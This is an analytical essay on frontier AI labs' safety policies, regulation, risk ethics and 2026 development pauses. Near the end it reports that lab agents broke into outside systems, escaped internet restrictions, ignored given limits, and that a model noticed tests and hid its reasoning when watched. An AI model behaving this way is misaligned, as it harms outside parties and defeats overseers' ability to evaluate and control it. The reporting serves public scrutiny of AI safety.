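A law solves that problem by imposing the same burden on every developer. If Anthropic's success has given it influence over lawmakers, that influence could matter more than voluntary policies.

Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, argued in late 2025 that the company had mostly used this influence to weaken regulation. His main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and let the state sue them over inadequate plans before anybody was harmed. Anthropic asked the legislature to drop enforcement before harm and instead hold companies responsible for "causing actual catastrophes". It also opposed a new state agency with power to set safety requirements, arguing that the field had no established best practices yet. By Samin's count, legislators fully met five of the company's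 nine requests and partly met three. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it never formally supported the bill, which the governor vetoed.

Samin makes several further charges, some of them based on sources he doesn't name:

- Anthropic opposed a rule that cloud companies must check who their customers are. The rule hardly affected Anthropic but did affect Amazon, one of its largest investors.
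- Its representatives told European officials in private that governments should not make scaling policies compulsory.
- Jack Clark, one of its founders, warned in 2025 that New York's RAISE Act could hurt smaller companies with multi-million-dollar fines, although the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their models.

He also grants that other AI companies behaved much worse.

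Anthropic responded to the complaint about SB 1047 by saying it wanted the bill to focus on frontier safety and avoid rules that could not adapt as the technology changed. Amodei defended this position more fully in 2026, arguing that nobody in 2023 and 2024 knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. The company therefore supported transparency first, so that lawmakers could use what they learned to write better rules later. He says Anthropic helped pass transparency laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315).

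This is a good argument against writing detailed technical standards too early, but a weaker one against SB 1047, which largely left companies to write their own safety plans. The state didn't need to know how AI would go wrong to check whether a company had followed its own plan. Clark's warning about the RAISE Act seems inconsistent with Amodei's later claim to have helped pass it, although between the two the governor negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's law. Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice for advanced models in July 2025, whatever its representatives had said in private.

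The transparency laws are still an achievement for the race to the top. They require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which Anthropic had been doing voluntarily. Here too, it is hard to say how much would have happened anyway. A California state senator wrote SB 53 after the veto of his stricter bill, SB 1047, which Anthropic had helped to water down. Anthropic, itself a frontier lab, said SB 53 was workable, which undercut rivals who claimed that no such law could be. But California might have had a stronger law a year earlier if Anthropic had supported SB 1047 without reservation.

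Anthropic admits that the larger hope has failed so far. It expected that when models reached dangerous levels, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act together. Instead its tests gave ambiguous results, and the US government turned towards competitiveness and growth. Williams and Freund concluded that a company that blames a lack of collective action should push harder for regulation. Later in 2026 Amodei did so, and he now wants compulsory testing by outsiders for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that does AI research by itself. He also wants the government to be able to block a model that fails, and says Anthropic will spend substantial money supporting the proposal.

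Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disputed what safety advocates gave up while they waited. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the post, led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy and is married to the company's president. One critic recalled that about three years earlier, safety advocates had to choose between asking governments to slow AI down directly, for instance by limiting the size of training runs, and building the tests and conditional promises behind scaling policies. The critic estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and money moved to the second plan. Someone who had defended that plan replied that the critic's view had held up better than their own.

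Karnofsky disagreed. He had seen almost no political support for limiting training runs, and thought events had counted even more heavily against calls for an immediate pause than against scaling policies. A METR employee also disputed the loss of talent, saying that only two or three of METR's staff had previously worked full-time on technical safety. Another participant then named fourteen staff members who had been in the AI safety community for years.

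Another commenter objected that Karnofsky treated political will as something that happens to AI companies, when their chief executives help to create it. This objection is harder to answer. Amodei made a pause less likely by writing dismissively about it. When he called for a slower pace in September 2026, Altman agreed the same day and matched his pledge to let outside evaluators in. OpenAI had its own reasons to respond after the attack on Hugging Face, but the episode still suggests that the head of a frontier lab can shift the debate quickly, and that Anthropic could therefore have tried earlier.

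### The quarrel with the defence department

In early 2026 the US defence department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a measure normally aimed at foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department with AI for classified work.

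This was an unusually clean test of the claim that somebody else would do the work anyway. The department replaced Anthropic with OpenAI almost at once. But OpenAI said its agreement respected the same two limits, and it added more explicit wording on surveillance after complaints from the public and its own staff. Critics doubted that the wording would bind the department. Even so, OpenAI would have been under much less pressure to promise anything if Anthropic had quietly signed. Anthropic's refusal seems to have changed the terms of OpenAI's agreement without stopping the work.

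Amodei has since proposed that the law should put autonomous weapons under the oversight of courts, legislators and senior officers. Such a law would cover every supplier, including those with no restrictions of their own.

Anthropic has influenced its rivals most where following it put them at little disadvantage. OpenAI could publish a framework, screen for questions about biological weapons or add a clause to a contract without falling behind. Promises to stop have also spread. The companies at Seoul agreed not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. But such a promise does little to hold a company back until the company has to act on it, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause, arguing that some of its commitments made sense only if other companies matched them. Each better model, by contrast, puts pressure on a rival's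 most consequential decisions, such as how much to spend and how soon to release. Unless a law or an agreement covers those decisions, a careful lab will probably hurry its rivals more than it encourages them to be careful.

### The investors' case

Some funders also bet that supporting a safety-focused lab would give careful people a say in how it behaved. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation Carlsmith later left for Anthropic, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board and served until 2021. In 2023 the board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to resign, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep him out against the opposition of the company's staff and investors.

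Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX later bought about $500 million of non-voting shares. After talking with Amodei, Moskovitz believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Some employees have since said that this was a priority at the time but never a promise. If Moskovitz misunderstood the company on such an important point, his investment gave him less influence than he thought.

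Tallinn has discussed his decision to invest in Anthropic more openly than most investors would. He accepts that it is fair to ask why somebody who worries about AI invests in it. His policy is roughly to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have raised the same amount from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. His shares also gain value if AI advances quickly, which is when the world most needs his donations. He had doubts about appearing to approve of the company and discussed them with other people before investing. He doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined, though he accepts that the difference may not be visible yet.

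The point about venture capital is convincing for Tallinn's money but less so for his reputation. He thinks that well-known investors who cared about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, which no venture capitalist could have done. A critic suggested that the whole safety community could have jointly withheld its money, recommendations and recruits, and that investors should at least publish their worries before they invest. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans and feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

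Tallinn's plan also depends on when he can sell. He acknowledged in 2025 that it works badly if powerful AI comes very soon, because shares can't fund grants until there is a market for them. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so early investors can now begin to turn theirs into grants. But if AI takes over as soon as Paul Christiano fears it might, much of the money will reach safety researchers too late for them to use.

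## How strong must the case be, and who may judge it?

Investors and customers choose to deal with a frontier lab, but the public never agreed to the risk it creates. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggests sorting people by whether they face a risk, benefit from it or decide about it, and then looking for troubling combinations. A frontier lab's executives do all three. Its customers face the risk and benefit from the product. A farmer who has never used a chatbot only faces the risk, unless AI later brings her better medicine or cheaper food.

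### When people may impose a risk without asking

Drivers are allowed to expose pedestrians to small risks, so a right against risk can't be absolute. The right could apply only above a certain probability of harm, but according to *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, nobody has proposed a credible way to choose that probability, and a fixed threshold would ignore what the risk is for. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a stranger seems acceptable for an ambulance but not for a prank.

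Some philosophers ask instead whether the person at risk gets a fair share of the benefit. On this view, everyone has a right not to face risks that others create, but others may override that right if the risk is part of a fair system that benefits that person. Driving roughly meets this condition, because pedestrians also ride buses and eat food delivered by lorry. The test applies to each person separately, so a large average benefit isn't enough. AI might pass if everyone had a secure claim to the cures and wealth it produced, but so far people have only the labs' predictions that the benefits will spread.

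The risk must also pass the two tests that critics applied to the bird flu experiments. It must be proportionate, meaning that the benefits outweigh the risk, and necessary, meaning that no safer method would achieve the same benefits. A risk can be proportionate without being necessary. A cure for most cancers would be a huge benefit, but it wouldn't justify building a dangerous general system if a narrower medical one could find the same cure.

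People are sometimes justified in doing serious harm without consent to prevent something much worse. A fire crew may blow up a house to stop a fire from reaching the rest of the town. This lesser-evil justification requires that the fire is real, that no less harmful method would stop it, and that the crew saves far more than it destroys. The town also owes the owner compensation, but nobody could compensate anyone after human extinction.

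A lab that says worse developers will otherwise build the same systems is making this kind of argument. Its case is in one respect easier to make than the fire crew's, because the owner loses a house for other people's sake, whereas a lab that really reduced the total risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9% would make everyone safer, including people who never consented. Most of them would probably accept that if they believed the figures, but the figures are the lab's own estimates.

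### What a year of delay costs

Carlsmith doesn't think that medical and economic benefits justify the present risk. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* drew wide attention to the dangers of AI, gives these benefits much more weight. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares AI development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing.

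His simplest calculation assumes the average person has 40 years left to live. If AI kept everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it still raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

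These limits compare launching now with never launching, but most people who want a pause want to launch later, when it is safer. Bostrom therefore also works out how long to wait:

best wait in years = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance (0.69 if it halves every year). The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ (1/40) and *m*₁ (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch immediately. With a 10% risk, waiting is worthwhile if research would cut the risk by at least a fifth in a year, to 8%. If research halves the risk every year, the best wait is 19 months when the risk starts at 10% and almost four years when it starts at 50%.

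The model probably overstates how many lives a short delay would lose, because most people now alive will not die for decades. Its death rate of 1 in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year among them, more than three times the 62 million that Bostrom's daily figure implies. With the lower figure, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it reduces the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the delay is worth it even for somebody who counts every death from disease against it. The deaths during a delay are a much stronger argument against a permanent ban, or against a pause in which safety research makes no progress.

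Waiting also favours some people over others. In Bostrom's model, a person with 60 years left should want to wait if the 10% risk would fall by at least 13% in a year, while a person with five years left should want to wait only if it would fall by at least 83%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have most to gain from an early launch, and that giving priority to the worst off would mean launching sooner. Because no date is best for everyone, a test that requires the risk to benefit each person separately is hard to satisfy.

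Bostrom would move quickly towards AGI and then perhaps pause briefly before using it widely, because researchers can learn most about safety from the finished system. His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or leaving an overhang. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

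A reader in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the patient in the surgery analogy has no say in the operation. People may care more about their children, or about living in a world they understand, than about living for 1,400 years. This is a serious objection to the analogy, but not to the paper's arithmetic. A second reader asked why the paper hadn't given more weight to longevity medicine as another way to save the same lives. Bostrom agreed that progress there would make it sensible to wait longer for superintelligence.

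The calculation also leaves out future generations, so it treats extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Bostrom explains in his introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had also planned to analyse the choice from a wider perspective, but left that analysis out for length. He told his critics that he wouldn't endorse the narrower perspective all things considered. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. So it is only a limited comfort that AI lab executives would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else.

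A critic who leaves out the benefit of earlier cures is ignoring millions of deaths. That benefit gives people a reason to accept a risk, but it doesn't entitle a company to accept the risk for them.

### Net benefit, ten times the cost, or an overwhelming case

The lowest standard a lab could set itself is to go ahead whenever it expects to do more good than harm. Suppose it estimates that its models add 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, while its research and influence remove 1.1. The lab meets this standard, but an error of a tenth of a point would erase the expected net benefit, and nobody can estimate these effects that precisely.

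In 2024 a researcher who had spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams proposed a stricter rule. Under it, benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms wouldn't justify imposing a significant risk on others, but benefits ten times as large might, if the people deciding were confident that their estimates weren't wrong by a factor of ten.

One reader replied that this rule would cripple many careful actors, because honest ones would then never do anything in AI that could cause great harm. If rival labs pose a total risk of 10%, a lab that adds 1 percentage point of its own would have to eliminate all of its rivals' risk to pass. The reader conceded that a crippling rule could still be right. But a rule that only the careful labs follow leaves AI development to the others, which those careful labs say they exist to prevent.

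The researcher then dropped the factor of ten in favour of requiring something like 95% confidence, after allowing for bias, that an action does more good than harm. Another reader wanted to ask how many people without a conflict of interest had studied the decision carefully, and how closely they agreed.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* says the case must be "overwhelming" and compares advancing capabilities to theft and murder. Most people think that even these are occasionally necessary, but they want far better evidence than usual before they believe it, particularly when the person claiming it stands to profit. In the comments, a critic complained that the essay asserted this burden of proof without arguing for it. Rohin Shah added that the claimed rewards for advancing capabilities didn't match his experience at the two places where he had done alignment research.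 On this view, alignment researchers are more likely to feel uncomfortable about contributing to a catastrophe, and their friends expect them to work on safety.

That may well be true of alignment researchers, but it is less convincing for the executives who decide whether to train the next model. Another argument for a higher standard doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

### The most optimistic group decides

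In 1939 Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He decided to tell no one, and other physicists may have done the same. When war broke out he changed his mind and confided in colleagues. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, write that this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. The secret could last only until one scientist who knew it thought it right to speak, however many others kept quiet.

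Their paper describes a situation in which several groups can each take a step that affects everyone, and each will take it if it judges that the step would do good. All of them mean well, and they are as likely to underestimate the step's value as to overestimate it. But one group is enough to take the step, so the most optimistic estimate decides whether it happens. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the same thing happens at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

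Suppose five groups each estimate the value of a step whose true value is −1, on a scale where anything above zero does good. Each group's estimate is the true value plus an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A group approves the step only if its error is greater than 1, which has a 16% chance. The chance that all five groups reject the step is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten groups, that chance is 82%.

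The groups can correct for this by requiring a higher estimate before they act. If the true values of possible steps are themselves spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two groups should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four groups only on an estimate above 1. The table applies several rules to five groups, for a harmful step worth −1 and a beneficial step worth +1. Requiring an estimate above 1.64 roughly corresponds to the proposal of 95% confidence.

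| Who can approve the step | Harmful step goes ahead | Beneficial step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group with an estimate above 0 | 58% | Over 99% |
| Any one group with an estimate above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| Any one group with an estimate above 1.64 | 2% | 78% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 97% |
| Only all five together | Under 1% | 42% |

Raising the standard from "any net benefit" to an estimate above 1 prevents most of the harm and almost none of the good. This is the argument for the burden of proof that the critic wanted. The bottom row shows the opposite danger, which is that good steps are blocked more often than not when every group has a veto. An international agreement to slow AI would have this problem if it required every country's signature.

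The correction works less well if some groups ignore it. If two of the five act on any estimate above zero while the other three wait for an estimate above 1, the harmful step still has a 34% chance of going ahead. As *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues, the curse affects groups that fail to allow for it, rather than groups in general.

The model also fits some decisions about AI better than others. It assumes that the value of a step doesn't depend on who takes it, and that one group's action settles the matter for everyone. Publishing a dangerous method or releasing an AI model that anyone can download comes close to meeting both conditions. Founding another careful lab doesn't, because its founders believe that it matters a great deal who builds AI. But that belief is subject to the same selection effect. People who thought a new safety-focused lab would do more harm than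 good didn't found one, so the founders were probably among the more optimistic of those who could have.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support Bostrom and colleagues' advice. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War in 1971. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, such as the grazier who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 and thought they could do "little harm". Strong deference to authority may also once have balanced the curse, whereas modern science rewards originality and being first. AI companies reward being first even more. If Ellsberg had been wrong, other people could still have repaired much of the damage,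 but nobody could do that after humans lost control of AI.

### Shares, salaries and the stock market

The calculation assumed the groups had no financial interest in their answers. Suppose such an interest raises every group's estimate by half a point without anyone noticing. The chance that at least one of the five approves the harmful step then rises from 58% to 84%, and the chance that a majority does, from 3% to 17%. A vote among labs protects well against one lab's unusual mistake but much less well against a bias they all share.

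When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, a reader asked why he was willing to accept shares in the company. His work could lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe, and he would lose money if the company acted on that. Carlsmith agreed that this was a conflict. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his family and his own freedom, and said he might give them up later. An Anthropic employee wrote that he never thought about the value of his shares when he argued inside the company for expensive safety measures. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them.

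Giving the shares to charity does less to remove the bias than it seems to. Anthropic matches some early employees' share donations three to one, on up to half of their holdings. Even if an employee wants nothing for himself, causes he cares about can therefore lose a great deal of money if the company slows down. Others in the discussion thought that having friends and colleagues who all believe in the company distorts judgement more than shares do, which is plausible, and selling the shares wouldn't remove that influence. Coxon gave up both influences when he left before any of his shares had vested.

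Senior leaders have the most money at stake and the most power. While OpenAI was drafting its safety framework, the researcher who later proposed the tenfold rule noticed that the draft didn't specify whether the company would release a model in the most dangerous category. A senior executive asked whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. After the researcher and others objected, OpenAI promised not to release such a model unless it could first reduce the risk, but its chief executive could still overrule the internal safety group on whether a model was safe enough. Anthropic showed a similar attitude in its 2024 letter on California's SB 1047, writing that sceptics of catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against it "at their own peril", although their choice would also put everyone else at risk.

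In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that this is why Amodei should not set the pace of AI development. Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei sincerely believes what he writes. He agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but argues that well-meaning people yield to commercial pressure in predictable ways. In September 2026, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public, amid talk of a $30 trillion market for its products. Karpf wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

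Karpf also complains that Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic, since they would make other labs adopt tests it already runs. He expects the company to revise the proposals when they get in its way. He prefers enforcement by public bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission, and doubts that outside evaluators could stay independent without government backing.

Later events support both sides. Anthropic's listing in November gave it thousands of new owners with an interest in growth. It still delayed its next model soon afterwards, although by then it had the investors' money. Amodei has also proposed giving the government power to block models, including Anthropic's own, which goes further than self-regulation. But Karpf's main point applies even if Amodei isn't selfish. When the head of the leading company proposes the rules, outsiders can't easily tell which parts protect the public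 and which protect the company's lead, and he may not be able to tell either.

### Whether outsiders would judge better

Defenders of the labs can reply that outsiders know less than a lab's own staff, who alone see how an unreleased model behaves from day to day. A regulator without that knowledge could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. Outsiders also have their own interests. The US defence department wanted fewer restrictions on Claude, politicians want economic growth before the next election, and campaigners have donors and reputations to protect. Some people in the safety community add that an organisation which tries to answer to the general public ends up speaking only through its press office, and would do better to answer to a small group that examines its decisions closely and publicly.

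These are good reasons to use the labs' knowledge, but weaker reasons to let the labs decide. Experts can be wrong, and *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* notes that for non-experts this possibility may be a dominant part of the risk. The two estimates of the danger from the bird flu experiments both came from experts, and they differed by a factor of more than three million.

Knowing the size of a risk is also different from knowing whether it is worth taking. In Bostrom's own analogy, the surgeon knows far more than the patient about the chances of success, but the patient still decides whether to have the operation. A lab's researchers may be the best people to estimate how much a new model adds to the risk of catastrophe, but they have no special expertise in how many years sooner cures would have to arrive to make up for it, or in whether an old person's interest in speed should outweigh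 a child's interest in waiting.

It is less clear who should decide instead. Bostrom and colleagues consider a majority vote among those able to take the step, but note that this would exclude people who lack the means only because they decided long ago that the step was wrong. A vote among frontier labs, for example, would leave out every researcher who refused to help build one. Bostrom and colleagues also mention the moral case for a vote among everyone the decision affects. For AI that would be everyone alive, and no institution could hold such a vote before each new model.

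Governments are the nearest substitute. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, based on the right to life protected by treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. If that is right, a state can't leave the decision to a company just because the company means well. An elected government also has a better claim than a chief executive to accept risks on its citizens' behalf, even if it judges those risks badly.

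But a government can accept risks only for its own citizens, and a catastrophe would also harm people in other countries. American approval of a dangerous model would give the farmer in another country no more say than Anthropic's approval does. If each country sets its own limit, the unilateralist's curse applies to governments too, because the most optimistic government is the most likely to let its companies go ahead.

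## Have AI labs kept the limits they set themselves?

No government yet sets the pace of AI development, so the public depends on the labs to restrain themselves. Most defences of acceleration also assume that they will. Building a lead helps only if the lab later uses the extra time for safety work, and a careful developer sets a useful example only if it stays careful when that becomes expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised restraint in various forms since 2018, long enough to compare their promises with their actions.

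### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful rival that came close to building AGI before it did, and to help that rival instead. It left the details to be worked out case by case. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions.

OpenAI has never announced that a rival met this condition. It came closest to joining forces with a rival in November 2023, when, according to press reports, the board that had just dismissed Altman asked Amodei about merging with Anthropic. Amodei declined, and there is no sign that the board was acting on the Charter.

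The suggested trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, looks less remote now. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of Anthropic's conduct, reports that its co-founder Jack Clark thinks an AI system will more likely than not be able to build a better version of itself by the end of 2028. If he is right, a rival could be about two years from something close to what the Charter describes. But OpenAI would decide whether the trigger had been met, as Alexander pointed out. The clause also applies only to a rival that is ahead, so OpenAI can avoid having to honour it by racing harder.

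OpenAI's Charter committed it to stop competing with a careful rival, but a later rule allows it to respond to a less careful one by loosening its own safety requirements. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) notes that OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. The framework also says that OpenAI would announce any such change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

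### Staying behind the frontier

Anthropic's early restraint, such as keeping most of its capabilities work unpublished, was less formal. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, people disagreed about whether it had broken a promise to stay behind the frontier.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, recalled that a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 had left him with much the same impression of Anthropic's policy as Moskovitz's. He thought Anthropic would build the strongest models it could for research but let other companies release theirs first.

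Critics haven't shown that Anthropic broke a promise to stay behind the frontier, since some employees deny that it ever made one and nobody has produced a document that contains one. But two people came away from talking to the chief executive with the idea that it would stay behind, which makes the misunderstanding harder to blame on one careless listener. The idea also helped Anthropic, because investors and recruits who worried about AI would have found such a company easier to support. A lab that benefits from such an impression ought to correct it.

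### The scaling policy before 2026

Anthropic calls the responsible scaling policy it released in September 2023 the first of its kind. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the containment levels of biology laboratories. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, describes the two levels that mattered most at the time. A level 2 model might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than an internet search. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge, so Anthropic would have to protect it better against theft and block dangerous answers. If the company could not add these protections immediately, it had to find a stopgap, such as weakening the model or postponing its release.

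In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent, but not for ordinary competition from another company.

The policy faced a small test in February 2025, when members of the safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were about to release their own models, and he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He ordered further tests anyway. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

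Three months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections as a precaution, although it had not established that the model needed them. It followed its rule on dangerous answers. However, eight days before the release it had narrowed its level 3 security standard against theft of the model, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

### Dropping the pledge to pause

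In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer promised a pause. Anthropic would now hold back a dangerous model only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also cited its ambiguous test results and governments' inaction.

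These are reasonable objections to a unilateral pause, but most of them could have been made in 2023. Anthropic already had rivals who might not stop, and its original rule made an exception for only the most extreme of them. The revised rule applies only in unusual circumstances. If American labs are as close together as Amodei says, Anthropic will seldom have the lead that would require it to stop.

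Nathan Calvin, the critic of Anthropic whom Amodei answered in October, objected to the revision and to a separate "frontier compliance framework" that Anthropic had written alongside its policy. He said the framework contained nothing binding about models used only inside the company. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. That defence is stronger for the details of testing, which go out of date quickly, than for a promise to stop. Such a promise is useful because it removes some flexibility when a company most wants it.

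Anthropic already had its first Mythos-class models that month, the most dangerous it had yet built, though nothing suggests that it changed the policy because of them. In June it made a different offer, to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker* described this as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

### The pauses of 2026

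Between August and November both companies stopped some of their work. The table lists what each announced.

| Announcement | What stopped | For how long | What prompted it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Training to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second | Its agents had attacked an outside company, and a new model was unusually good at hacking | GPT-6 Astra went to selected customers from 3 September |
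| Anthropic, 31 August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests | Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September |
| OpenAI, by 25 September | Other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models | Until it is confident of better safeguards | An agent in training got round its internet restrictions | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
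| Anthropic, 26 October, with more detail on 30 November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to Anthropic | Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety work falls short |
| Anthropic, 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse | Filters that were not yet good enough | No general release so far |

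OpenAI gives the August dates in *Path to Astra*. Press Trust of India reported the cause of the September pause, but the Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

The August pause was expensive for OpenAI, but it did not settle whether Astra was safe. According to Rodriguez, outside testers found that the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests proved little. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. OpenAI did restrict the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group, which protects against criminals but does less about a model that behaves well because it has noticed the test.

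OpenAI acted more firmly with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. OpenAI then dropped a planned release because of a fault in the model's behaviour. Defenders of acceleration had promised this kind of restraint, although only OpenAI had seen the results and made the decision.

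### What Amodei asked for in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. By pacing, he meant that labs would keep training models but take long enough to align and safeguard each one, and that outsiders would confirm they had. He wanted independent evaluators to have the same access as employees, labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek similar agreements with China.

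Anthropic committed only to embedded evaluators. The limits on pace depended on other labs, and also on governments, because competition law restricts what rivals can agree to. The idea of embedded evaluators comes from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, says such evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

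Under this promise, METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. They estimated that progress had doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speedup to Anthropic's own use of AI. A company trying to reassure people would be unlikely to publicise that result by choice. But *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could report its findings but had no power to stop anything.

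The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours. Of the three, only OpenAI's Sam Altman matched the pledge on evaluators. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* as calling the plan an attempt to curb China's development and protect American dominance.

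The New Indian Express objects that compliance with the international part of the plan would be hard to verify. Amodei's model for a speed limit on self-improving AI was SALT, the arms control talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty likewise left out underground explosions because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance. Embedded evaluators could solve this problem in AI labs that let them in, but China has not agreed to admit any.

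The same article notes that Amodei asked the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead over China, mainly by restricting chip sales. It cites a preprint that models a race between two developers, where one possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, and cutting its chip supply does not increase that fear. The essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing accident information with Beijing.

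### What the labs did next

Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic released two more models in November. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for research at Anthropic, told CNBC that the company had called for "pacing, not pausing".

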